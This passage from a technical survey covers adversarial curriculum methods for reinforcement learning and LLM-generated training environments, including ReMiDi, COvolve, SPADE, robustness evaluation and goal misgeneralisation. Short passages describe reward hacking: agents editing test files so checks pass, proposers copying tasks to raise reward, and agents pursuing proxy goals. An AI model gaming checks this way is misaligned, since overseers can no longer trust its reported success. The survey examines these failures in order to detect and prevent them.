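The algorithm for this objective is ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions. The theoretical version trains a new policy against a new adversary in each round, and combines the policies by using the earliest one that applies to the current history. The version in the experiments uses robust level replay with several buffers and a single network. With the T-mazes and ordinary mazes, it works like this:

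1. The program runs robust replay with regret as the score. The first buffer fills with T-mazes, and the agent learns to guess.
2. After 1,000 iterations, the program starts a new buffer.
3. For every candidate level, it repeats the agent's actions on all the levels in the earlier buffers and compares the observations.
4. If the candidate gives exactly the same observations throughout as some earlier level, the program rejects it. This excludes the T-mazes, so the new buffer fills with ordinary mazes.
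5. The agent trains on the new buffer, but only on the parts of its episodes that it can distinguish from the earlier levels.
6. The program starts further buffers in the same way, up to a fixed number, and then continues with the last one.

In the experiment, the T-mazes had randomly generated boundaries, so no two layouts were identical, and a program that removed duplicate layouts would have kept them all. ReMiDi recognised the mazes as equivalent because they gave the agent the same observations.

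### The experiments

Beukman and colleagues first used a game with six levels, two actions and one decision per episode, and ran it 50 times. When each level had its own observation, ordinary regret training found the best action for every level. They then grouped the levels into pairs and gave both levels in a pair the same observation. Calculated from the listed rewards, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1.0 for one pair and 0.175 for each of the other two. Regret training soon chose levels only from the first pair and left the agent's regret on the other two pairs higher than necessary. ReMiDi reached the lowest achievable regret on all three.

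In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes and the rest were ordinary mazes with 25 blocks. The program calculated the exact best return from the shortest route, so poor regret estimates can't explain the results. Over ten runs, robust replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on unfamiliar mazes. ReMiDi switched from T-mazes to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test mazes.

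ReMiDi also did better when the adversary could blindfold the agent by replacing its observations with zeros. Robust replay trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels but still solved many test mazes. An agent can therefore learn something useful from levels with high irreducible regret, though not from the T-mazes, which end after one move.

In another experiment, the agent chooses one of 64 levers. If it can see which lever is correct, it gets 1 for pulling that one and −1 for any other. If it can't, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing uniformly when the correct lever is hidden gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret can't exceed 2 when it is visible. ReMiDi and robust replay both solved the hidden version about one time in 64, as expected from guessing. ReMiDi solved the visible version every time, but robust replay hardly ever trained on that version and failed to solve it.

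Scoring levels by learnability would have avoided the trap, because a success rate of one in 64 gives a score of only 0.015. Scoring them by the variance of returns, which Monette and colleagues offer as an interpretation of learnability, would not have avoided it. The hidden rewards are ten times as large, so the variance is about 6.2 for hidden levers and at most 1 for visible ones.

The last experiment used four simulated robots. On ordinary levels, the robot had to walk forward while the adversary scaled its actions. On the other levels, it had to guess the sign of one component of its action, and received 10,000 if it was right or −10,000 if it was wrong. The table gives average returns over ten runs in tests of undisturbed walking.

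| | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust replay with regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Replay with a minimax score | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The differences are several times the standard deviations. The minimax adversary fails for a similar reason, since no walking level can reduce the robot's reward as much as a wrong guess does.

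These experiments show that stagnation can happen and that ReMiDi can overcome it. The comparison left out domain randomisation, so it doesn't establish that ReMiDi is the best solution. Half of the random levels in the maze and lever experiments were ordinary, so randomisation would have given the agent plenty of useful practice.

### Why ReMiDi remains a proof of concept

Beukman and colleagues call ReMiDi a proof of concept. In theory it may need as many rounds as there are levels, which is impractical for a space of $10^{47}$ mazes. They used only a few buffers, four in the maze experiments, each with 256 levels. To fill the fourth, the program has to compare every candidate with the 768 levels in the first three. Using a single network avoids storing several policies, but later updates can change what the agent does on earlier levels, so the guarantee that its regret stays the same becomes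 approximate.

ReMiDi also has to determine which histories are possible on the earlier levels. It can do this by replaying actions, but only if the levels are deterministic. For random levels, Beukman and colleagues suggest making the random seed part of the level or training a model to estimate how likely a history is. Including the seed can create new irreducible regret. An agent that bets on a coin toss has no regret if the toss is random, but it has high regret if each outcome counts as a separate level with its own best bet.

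They designed their experiments to have high irreducible regret, and acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, because in many of these one policy can do well on every level. Inaccurate regret estimates also accidentally help prevent stagnation, since the adversary doesn't reliably find the levels with the highest regret. Better estimates could make stagnation more common.

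### Other ways to avoid stagnation

Much recent work still measures regret against the best policy for each level, including papers by Monette and colleagues (2025), Mead and colleagues (2026), and Liu and Chen (2026). Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the agent only with policies that have the same observations, but they still choose the best policy separately for each level. This doesn't change the regret in the T-mazes, because "always go left" is one of those policies. They study partial observation only in theory, and suggest a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' for cases where the gap is large.

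The comparison does help if the program treats levels that look alike as a single level. Suppose it places the goal on either side of a T-maze with equal probability in each episode. The best policy and the guessing agent then both average 0, so the agent's regret is 0 and the adversary switches to ordinary mazes. The program has to compare average returns, because a regret estimate based on the agent's best past episode would still be 1. The designer also has to know which parameters are hidden and how often each value occurs, and gives up protection against the worst hidden value. If the adversary can still choose the frequencies, it can put the goal on the side where the agent is less likely to go, and the irreducible regret returns.

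SAMPLR, which corrects hidden parameters to their true distribution, is not enough by itself. Beukman and colleagues point out that it assumes the adversary's levels cover everything in the true distribution, which is false when the adversary only chooses T-mazes.

Another approach is to remove levels on which the agent makes no progress. The first stage of Liu and Chen's method abandons levels the agent keeps failing, so it would usually remove a T-maze if the required return is well above 0. It would also remove a level that is only too hard for now, though the program may reach similar levels again by other paths. The second stage keeps levels with high positive value loss, so T-mazes that entered the buffer at that point could stay there.

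The easiest protection is to train on some random levels as well. Monette and colleagues note that replay methods tend to work best this way in practice, even though it weakens the minimax regret guarantee. If ordinary mazes are common among the random levels, the agent keeps practising them regardless of which levels the adversary chooses. If they are rare, the designer can look for levels that stay in the buffer through many replays without any change in the agent's success rate, and check whether the agent's observations gave it enough information to solve them.

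## Environments written by language models

In the methods described so far, the adversary sets values in a simulator that a person has written. It can't change the simulator's rules, so for every maze it builds, the program runs, walls stop the robot, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. A language model can write the rules as well as set the values. The free parameters $\theta$ are then the text of a program, so a level can contain anything the model can express in code, such as moving traffic or a different task.

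A designer who allows this has to check every level for faults that a fixed list of parameters would prevent. The program may crash, or it may run but offer no way to succeed. A shortest-path search can't determine whether success is possible if the rules change from level to level. The program may also reward the wrong thing. For example, if a maze program counts any position within two squares of the goal as an arrival, the robot can collect the reward from the far side of a wall. Regret, learnability and the other scores all depend on the agent's returns, so a faulty reward corrupts them too.

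The idea of using language models to write environments came partly from robotics. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes progressively harder parkour courses, and RoboGen, which generates tasks and scenes in simulation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers OMNI-EPIC, which adds a model that keeps only tasks it judges learnable and novel.

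### COvolve: code on both sides

Sygkounas and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to write the policies as well as the levels. Both are Python programs, and the method trains no neural network. Starting from one simple level, each round of COvolve goes like this:

1. The model writes several variants of an existing policy, and the program keeps the one that does best on the newest level.
2. The program plays every stored policy on every stored level for 100 episodes. This gives a table of success rates, with $m_{ij}$ for policy $i$ on level $j$.
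3. It calculates the mixture of policies whose worst average over the stored levels is highest.
4. The model reads the policies' code and their weights in the mixture, and writes several variants of the newest level. The program stores the one on which the mixture does worst.

The mixture in step 3 is

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of using policy $i$. The agent draws one policy at the start of an episode and follows it to the end.

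The mixture protects against forgetting. Suppose an old policy solves every open maze but only 20 per cent of mazes with keys, while a new policy solves 90 per cent of mazes with keys but only 40 per cent of open ones.

| | Open maze | Maze with keys | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy only | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Each policy half the time | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Equilibrium mixture (old policy 5 times in 13) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

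The mixture is still a crude remedy, because it draws a policy at random, regardless of the level. If the agent can see the whole maze, a single program could check for locked doors and then use the method that suits, succeeding at least 90 per cent of the time in mazes with or without them. The guarantee also covers only the stored levels, not every level the model could write.

The experiments covered grid mazes with locked doors, continuous navigation among rectangular obstacles, and city driving in the CARLA simulator. Only the driving task is partially observed. Like any minimax adversary, this one would generate impossible levels if unconstrained, so the designers supplied code to prevent that. A search checks whether each maze has a route through its doors and keys, with up to 1,000 retries. The navigation task uses a similar check that accounts for the agent's width. For driving,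 the prompt forbids buses, trucks and anything else that could make a collision unavoidable.

On the levels from its own run, the latest policy did worse on earlier levels, while the mixture held up. The main curves come from one run, with a second in the appendix. Sygkounas and colleagues also tested two runs on standard levels that the model had not written:

| | Latest policy | Even mixture | COvolve |
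|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

COvolve's mixture beat the latest policy only in driving, and a lead of 0.09 across two runs is weak evidence. The three mazes are much simpler than the ones the model wrote, so results on them can't show which method is better.

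The model failed when it tried to write a policy for the hardest level directly, so the intermediate levels were necessary. Each was a small edit of the previous level. The objective alone wouldn't have produced them, because a minimax adversary is rewarded for levels that no policy can solve yet.

Sygkounas and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on some of the levels. PPO solved 12 per cent of episodes on the first maze level and none on two later ones. These results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GPT-5.2's best maze policy is a planner built on A*, a standard path-search algorithm the model had already learned. PPO's low score on the simplest level also suggests that it was poorly configured or trained too little.

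### EnvHarness: wrapping an environment that already works

One can avoid many of these checks by leaving the original program alone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, put a layer of code between the agent and an existing environment. The layer can make three kinds of change, which they illustrate with a household task, "put a clean mug on the desk":

- A Stage changes the starting state by carrying out some actions first, such as shutting the mug in a drawer.
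- A Contract changes what the agent may do or see. It might block a command or cut the description of a room to two sentences.
- A Chain joins two tasks into one episode, and the agent has to complete both.

The original checker still determines whether the agent has succeeded. A Stage can only produce states reachable through ordinary actions, though some of those actions may be impossible to undo.

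A language model called EnvRigger chooses the changes. It reads the agent's successful and failed attempts at a task, describes the weakness it finds, and writes a Stage, a Contract or both. The agent then tries the altered task several times. EnvRigger accepts the change, revises it or rejects it, mainly according to how often the agent succeeded. (Chains are outside this loop, and Huang and colleagues paired their tasks at random.)

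This rule differs from regret because it doesn't depend on what the best possible agent could achieve, so the minimax regret guarantees don't apply. If the agent completes a solvable task one time in ten, its regret is 0.9 out of 1, and a regret adversary has a strong incentive to keep the task as it is. EnvRigger aims for a success rate in a middle range, so it would try to make the task easier, perhaps by cleaning the mug in advance. This is closer to learnability, but EnvRigger uses a written diagnosis to decide what to change.

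In the main experiments, a language model turned the attempts into short written advice, called skills, which the agent could consult on new tasks. No weights changed in these experiments. The table compares skills from original and altered environments, with results averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Original | Altered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), familiar types | 63.3 | 66.2 | 2.9 |
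| ALFWorld, unfamiliar types | 61.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.5 | 41.6 | 3.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 49.9 | 52.6 | 2.7 |
| OfficeQA (office questions) | 54.4 | 56.2 | 1.8 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 45.9 | 49.2 | 3.3 |

The gain of 9.0 points is the exception, as the gains on WebArena, SWE-bench Verified and OfficeQA are no larger than about one standard deviation between runs. The advantage persisted with more environments. After 300 environments, Huang and colleagues measured 54.8 per cent on software repair with altered environments, 52.1 per cent with original ones and 50.4 per cent with tasks from an existing generator.

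They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which is the more relevant test here. Success rose from 81.4 to 87.9 per cent on familiar household tasks and from 66.0 to 67.4 per cent on a shopping site, but fell slightly on unfamiliar household tasks, from 89.6 to 88.8 per cent. The largest gain from skills, which was on unfamiliar household tasks, did not reappear when the model's weights were trained.

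Other methods also diagnose the agent's weaknesses but write new code. *TRACE* (2026) prompts a model with examples of what an agent does wrong to write a whole environment that teaches the missing skill. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the model being trained repeatedly redesigns the generator of its own grid puzzles. Both approaches can produce tasks that a wrapper could not, but they have no existing checker to rely on.

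### Proposers and solvers

Much recent work trains language models in pairs. A proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. The proposer and solver are often the same model with different prompts.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts asymmetric self-play, in which the proposer earns a reward when the solver fails. Like a minimax adversary, such a proposer does best with impossible tasks. Other methods avoid this by rewarding the proposer according to the solver's success rate $s$. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes and solves tasks without any external data, and the proposer's reward for coding tasks is

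$$r = 1 - s \quad \text{if } 0 < s < 1$$

This reward is zero for tasks that the solver always or never completes. *Absolute Zero* calls it a learnability reward, but $1-s$ is the solver's regret on a task that a perfect solver would always complete. The reward is highest for tasks the solver rarely completes, unlike $p(1-p)$, the score in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). As with learnability, excluding tasks with no successes also removes some that are hard but possible, because $s$ is estimated from only a few attempts, such as the eight in *Explorer-Zero* (2026).

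*CompassPlay* (2026) tested how much the proposer reward from *Absolute Zero* contributes, using a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The control run trained only on the solver's objective, though this also changed the proposer because the two share weights. Rewarding the proposer raised average coding accuracy from 55.0 to 56.9 per cent and left mathematics accuracy about the same, at 47.7 per cent with the reward and 48.0 without it. The untrained model scored 46.6 on coding and 40.5 on mathematics, so most of the improvement came without rewarding the proposer. However, the control was run only once.

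CompassPlay's own reward rests on the observation that two equally difficult tasks can teach different things. It compares gradients, the directions in which training would move the solver's weights:

$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the new task, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the average gradient on a set of reference problems. The reward is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if a small step on the new task would not help with the reference problems. Over three runs, this reward raised the *Absolute Zero* result by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, but the mathematics gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The reference set also consisted of 32 mathematics problems, so the reward steered the proposer towards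 the subject of the test even though the solver trained only on code.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, came closest to PAIRED. One model writes complete environments in Python, adds a hint to each, and then learns to act in them. Its regret is estimated as

$$r_D = \bar{r}_{\text{with hint}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without hint}}$$

from 16 attempts of each kind. The model with the hint takes the antagonist's place, so an impossible environment again earns nothing from this term. In training, regret makes up only 40 per cent of the proposer's reward. The other 60 per cent is for environments that the solver wins between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and it shrinks outside that range.

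A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE averaged 58.3 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. The same model scored 50.2 before this training and 53.0 when trained instead on RLVE, a hand-built set of 400 environments. RLVE is a strong baseline because it adjusts its difficulty, but training on it made the model worse at competition mathematics, which accounts for some of the gap. SPADE's lead was only 1.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. On these smaller models, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches because the hints often made performance worse.

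| | Proposer's reward | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero*, re-run in *CompassPlay* | $1-s$ for $0<s<1$ | 1.9 coding, −0.3 mathematics | same loop, proposer unrewarded |
| *CompassPlay* | alignment of gradients | 3.4 coding, 2.3 mathematics | same loop, proposer unrewarded |
| Liu and colleagues | regret from hints, plus a 40–60% success range | 5.3 (30B), 1.7 (8B), 1.6 (4B) | hand-built environments |
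| Huang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | none; accepts by success rate | 6.5 familiar, −0.8 unfamiliar household tasks | original environments |

Only the last two rows use an existing set of environments as the baseline. Liu and colleagues also tried environments that a stronger model, GPT-5.5, had written in advance. These gave 53.0, which suggests that adapting to the solver matters, although that run also lacked SPADE's memory of earlier environments. In another run, they rewarded the proposer based on how far the solver's success departed from its recent average, which gave 55.9. SPADE's lead over that run could have come from regret or from the preferred range of success rates, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

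### What these agents can't observe

An agent that repairs software almost never sees the whole state. The state includes every file in the project, while the observation is the output of the latest command and the history is the transcript so far. The agent can resolve its uncertainty about an unopened file by using a step to read it, but no command reveals the user's next request. The tool-use environments in SPADE contain both kinds of uncertainty. The agent can learn about a simulated database only by calling tools, and it receives three to five instructions one at a time.

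Some of Liu and colleagues' environments must be partially observed, although the paper describes them as fully observed. Their introductory example is a word-guessing game whose state includes the secret word, and they instruct the proposer to include hidden state. The solver's behaviour also suggests partial observation. In transcripts from early in training, it worked out an entire answer before acting and couldn't recover when the environment rejected the format. By step 300, it gathered evidence first. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent submitted repairs without running the failing test until a Contract that rejected untested submissions forced it to run the test first.

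Hidden information can also distort the proposer's reward. In the T-maze, for example, the agent must guess whether the goal is on the left or the right. It succeeds half the time without help, which is in the middle of SPADE's preferred range, and a hint that favours the correct side creates positive regret. The proposer would then earn a high reward for a task with nothing to learn. The prompt forbids hints that reveal the exact answer, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Hints also state the expected answer format, so part of the measured regret may come from formatting.

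A Contract that permanently hides a necessary fact could also pass EnvRigger's test by bringing the success rate down to a middling level. The success rate also doesn't show how often such a condition occurs in real work. If a proposer usually puts the fault in the first file the error message names, the solver may learn not to open the others.

### Invalid tasks, faulty checkers and lost variety

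Designers usually filter out invalid tasks before the agent trains on them. *Explorer-Zero* discards malformed tasks and those whose completion it can't verify, and gives the proposer no reward for them. In the coding loop of *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the proposer supplies a program and an input, and the answer comes from running the program, so it is correct even if the proposer is wrong about what the program does. Tool-use environments need more elaborate checks. Liu and colleagues test each success criterion under several random seeds and have a language model judge whether some tool can satisfy it.

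Even with a gate, the share of valid tasks can fall steadily during training, which *ANCORA* (2026) calls validity collapse. In exploratory runs on program verification, one possible remedy, giving partial credit for well-formed but unsuccessful output, repeatedly made final performance worse, apparently because the model learned to produce the rewarded structure without solving the problem. These runs weren't controlled comparisons, and *ANCORA* presents its advice to "gate, do not grade" only as a design principle.

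A faulty checker is harder to notice because training appears to go well. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) calls a checker hackable if an agent can earn the target reward without doing what the instruction requires. For example, an agent that can edit the test files may change them so that the tests pass. The paper's method runs a known correct solution, records which files it changes, and copies only those files into a separate sandbox where the checker runs. If the list is too broad, altered files can still reach the checker. Keeping an environment's original checker, as EnvHarness does, avoids new faults but keeps any existing ones.

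Proposers also repeat tasks. SPADE's proposer normally draws on documents from a collection of 15,000 on mathematics and science. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents, it wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By their measure, 100 environments contained the equivalent of about 68 distinct ones with the documents and 4 without. The average test score fell from 58.3 to 53.5, still above the untrained model's.

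In *CompassPlay*'s theorem-proving experiments, the proposer was given a solved theorem and received a higher reward for new theorems whose proofs had similar gradients. The easiest way to raise the reward was to copy the original, and at one point 96 per cent of eligible proposals were near copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by $1-J$, where $J$ is the overlap in wording with the original, suppressed the copying.

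*R-Diverse* (2026) points out that tasks with different wording can still exercise the same reasoning, and that a proposer can vary its tasks within each batch but repeat them in later ones. A designer should therefore compare new tasks with those from much earlier in training, and compare the steps needed to solve them as well as their text.

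## Testing the trained policy and the goal it has learned

To find out what the trained agent can do, the designer has it play levels that the adversary didn't choose.

### Hand-designed levels

Researchers usually test a trained agent first on levels designed by people, such as Labyrinth or the Formula One circuits. These levels differ from anything in training, and failures on them are easy to interpret because an observer can see the agent miss a turn or re-enter the same dead end.

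A small set of test mazes can give misleading scores. Suppose a policy can solve 70 per cent of the mazes that people tend to design. Its score on eight of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so it could easily solve five while an equally good policy solves seven. Giving the policies more attempts at the same eight mazes doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of mazes.

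The choice of test levels can also favour one strategy. For example, a wall-following robot would do well on a test made up only of mazes without loops, but it can fail in other mazes. Rutherford and colleagues call hand-designed levels arbitrary and point out that such levels don't test the central claim for these methods, that the agent copes with the worst solvable levels.

One remedy is to design families of levels instead of single layouts. In 2021 Jiang and colleagues included two kinds of maze that a program generates afresh for every attempt. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated four-legged robots with seven families of held-out test terrain, including stairs, trenches and waves. Each family has 64 examples at each of four strengths, which makes 1,792 levels. The score no longer depends on a few layouts,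 although people still chose the families.

They also test one feature at a time. For example, they raise the height of the stairs while keeping everything else flat, and record the greatest height at which the robot succeeds half the time. A separate test on flat ground shows whether the robot got worse at ordinary walking while learning to handle rough terrain.

### The agent's worst levels

To test robustness directly, Rutherford and colleagues introduced the CVaR of success in 2024. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average loss in the worst cases. Here it is the average success rate on the worst α per cent of sampled levels. The test goes like this:

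1. Generate 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Have the agent play each level ten times.
3. Select the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Have the agent play the selected levels again, and average its success rate over the new plays only.
5. Repeat this for every training run, and report the mean and standard error across runs for several values of α.

The replay in step 4 distinguishes levels where the policy is weak from levels where it was unlucky. Consider a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every level, and so has no weak levels. If it plays each level ten times, it will by chance succeed six times or fewer on about 1.3 per cent of the levels, or 128 of the 10,000. The worst 1 per cent will therefore have an average success rate of only 58 per cent in the first ten plays. When the agent plays those levels again, the average returns to 90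 per cent.

The table gives the expected results for this policy and for two others that really are weaker on 1 per cent of levels.

| True success rate | Worst 1% in the first plays | Same levels, played again | True worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every level | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% on most levels, 20% on the rest | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| 90% on most levels, 70% on the rest | 56% | 85% | 70% |

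The last row shows a weakness of the test. Ten plays can't reliably distinguish a success rate of 70 per cent from one of 90, so only about a quarter of the selected levels are actually the hard ones, and the replay gives too favourable a result. The result is always too favourable on average, because no set of levels of the same size can be harder than the hardest set. Playing each level more often in step 2 reduces this error.

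Gilewicz and colleagues have their robots play every level in two rounds of four episodes. The program ranks levels on one round and scores them on the other, then swaps the rounds and averages the two results. To show why ranking and scoring need separate rounds, they give an example of 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5. If the same four episodes were used for both, the worst quarter of the levels would appear to have a success rate of 0.19.

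CVaR covers only the levels that the random generator produces, so a kind of level that occurs once in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. Hand-designed levels are still necessary for such cases. The designer also needs to screen out unsolvable levels, which could otherwise make up the entire worst 1 per cent.

Two agents' CVaR scores are usually computed on different levels, because the agents struggle on different levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compare agents level by level, counting how many levels one method solves more often than the other. This shows whether one method is better on almost all levels or each is better on some. Gilewicz and colleagues also check for noise. They have 40 episodes per method on each level, from five training runs. With that many episodes, two identical policies that succeed half the time would still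 differ by about 9 percentage points on a typical level, so a difference of that size on one level is not evidence that either method is better.

### Making a comparison fair

Which of two methods does better can depend on what the researchers held equal. Most adversarial methods have the agent play some levels only to score them, without training on them. The table shows how many steps the simulator runs, with typical settings, for each step the agent trains on.

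| Method | Simulated steps per training step |
|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1 |
| Robust replay, half of the levels replayed | 2 |
| PAIRED, counting the antagonist's steps | 2 |
| ACCEL, training only on replayed levels | 3 |
| Sampling for Learnability, one robot | 2.5 |
| Sampling for Learnability, mazes | 8.6 |

Robust replay uses twice as many simulated steps per gradient update as randomisation, so a comparison depends on whether the methods get equal steps, updates or computing time. Randomisation gets twice as many updates when steps are equal, but its lead is often smaller when computing time is equal, because scoring a level takes less time than training on it.

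Published comparisons differ in how they equalize training across methods. Rutherford and colleagues gave their own method fewer updates in two environments, so that it took no more computing time than the other methods, but gave all methods the same number of updates in the other two. Gilewicz and colleagues fixed the number of simulated steps, including those from scoring plays, but didn't count the steps of PAIRED's antagonist, so PAIRED simulated twice as many steps as the others. Simulated steps are the right measure for a slow simulator or a physical robot, and computing time is the right measure for a fast simulator. Reporting updates, simulated steps and computing time is safest.

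Li and colleagues note that current methods assume the adversary can interact with the agent without limit, so a ranking from a long training run may not hold when only a few interactions are possible.

Several training runs with different random seeds are essential, and five may be too few. In the walking benchmark, a version of PAIRED in which the two agents imitate each other averaged 70.3 per cent on one robot, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points between runs. Randomisation on easy terrain averaged 90.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the best method reached 91.2 per cent. By the usual test, randomisation was significantly worse than the best method, but PAIRED, despite its much lower average, was not, because its runs varied so much. On another robot, some runs never learned to walk. Readers need the result of every run to see such differences.

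Gilewicz and colleagues also compared 13 methods with the best one on every robot and set of levels without correcting for the number of comparisons. Some of the significant differences are therefore probably due to chance.

The randomisation baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, as the unequal block limits in the 2020 maze experiments showed. If the new method starts with empty rooms or flat ground, randomisation should also have the chance to train on easy levels. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the adversary helped or only the easy start did.

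### A large comparison on walking robots

Most comparisons in the field come from teams proposing a method. The benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues is the largest recent one from researchers who did not help develop PAIRED, replay or ACCEL. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with each of 14 curricula, repeating each combination five times, for 350 runs in total. Four robots trained for a billion steps, and the fifth, which their university built, trained for 300 million.

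A level has eight parameters, which set its slope, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. The robot can't see the terrain. It succeeds if it never falls and ends far enough from its starting point. To adjust the difficulty, the program moves a random level $\theta$ towards flat ground:

$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}})$$

At $d = 0.25$, for example, a step of 8 centimetres becomes one of 2 centimetres. One baseline is randomisation that trains only at $d = 0.1$. Another method, a terrain curriculum that robotics teams commonly use, makes a level harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier when they cover less than half of the distance they were commanded to walk.

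The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for three of the robots. "Random" means random levels at $d = 0.25$, and "held-out" means the seven designed families.

| | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out | Spot, random | Spot, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation, full difficulty | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 14.9 | 9.9 |
| Randomisation, easy terrain | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 8.0 |
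| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| Robust replay | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 | 14.3 | 10.2 |
| Robust replay, scored by learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 | 17.6 | 14.9 |

On random levels, an easy start explains most of the differences. Randomisation on easy terrain did far better than robust replay on Go1 and Barkour, and slightly better than ACCEL. However, the test difficulty, $d = 0.25$, favours easy training because it is much closer to the easy baseline's training levels than to full difficulty. Gilewicz and colleagues chose this difficulty because no method solved more than 19 per cent of the full-difficulty levels on Go1, or more than 5 per cent on Go2, Barkour and Spot.

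On easy held-out terrain, by contrast, ACCEL, the terrain curriculum and replay scored by learnability all beat randomisation. On Barkour, replay scored by learnability was among the weaker methods on random levels but the best on held-out ones. For three of the five robots, the best method on random levels was not the best on held-out terrain, so a designer who tested on only one of these sets could pick the wrong method.

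No method was best in every case. For each of the 20 combinations of five robots and four sets of levels, the benchmark identifies a leading group, made up of the best method and those not significantly worse. The terrain curriculum was in this group 13 times, ACCEL was in it 11 times, and randomisation at full difficulty was never in it. Plain PAIRED was in it only on Spot, where all 14 methods scored within 4 points of each other on random levels.

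These results count against PAIRED and untuned randomisation, but they are weaker evidence about regret as an objective. The basic versions of replay and ACCEL used positive value loss, which has a poor record as an estimate of regret. The version labelled Sampling for Learnability is actually robust replay with a learnability score, and it does not regularly rebuild the buffer. All methods also shared one training algorithm and one set of network sizes. The success of the terrain curriculum shows how much a good measure of difficulty can help when a designer has one.

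### When a capable agent has the wrong goal

An agent that fails in a new maze may lack the skill to reach the goal, or it may navigate well but to the wrong place, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of almost every training maze. A policy that always goes to that corner earns nearly as much reward as one that finds the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else in a test maze, the mouse may still run to the corner.

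"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal here. The designer never rewarded it, but it produced the same behaviour as the true goal in nearly all of training. Saying that an agent pursues a proxy goal only describes how it behaves. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated failures in video games where agents pursued proxy goals. Such failures can be worse than a lack of skill, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing the wrong goal.

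The 2025 study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether adversarial training prevents this. It treats the true goal $R$ and the proxy goal $\tilde{R}$ as two reward functions for the same levels. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

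$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can take the shortest route to the corner, stay there and get no cheese. A level where walls cut off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy gets zero true return there.

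The study assumes that a small share $a$ of training levels and a larger share $b$ of deployment levels are distinguishing. The dangerous case is when $a$ is close to 0 and $b$ is close to 1.

### What the two theorems prove

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value of its objective. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If $a \le \epsilon$, some policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value in training but pursues the proxy when deployed, where its average return is more than $bC$ below the best possible.

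A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most $a$, the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing. If that fraction is 1 per cent, the policy can fail on all of them and still be within 0.01 of the best average. If every level in deployment is distinguishing with $C = 0.8$, the same policy loses more than 0.8.

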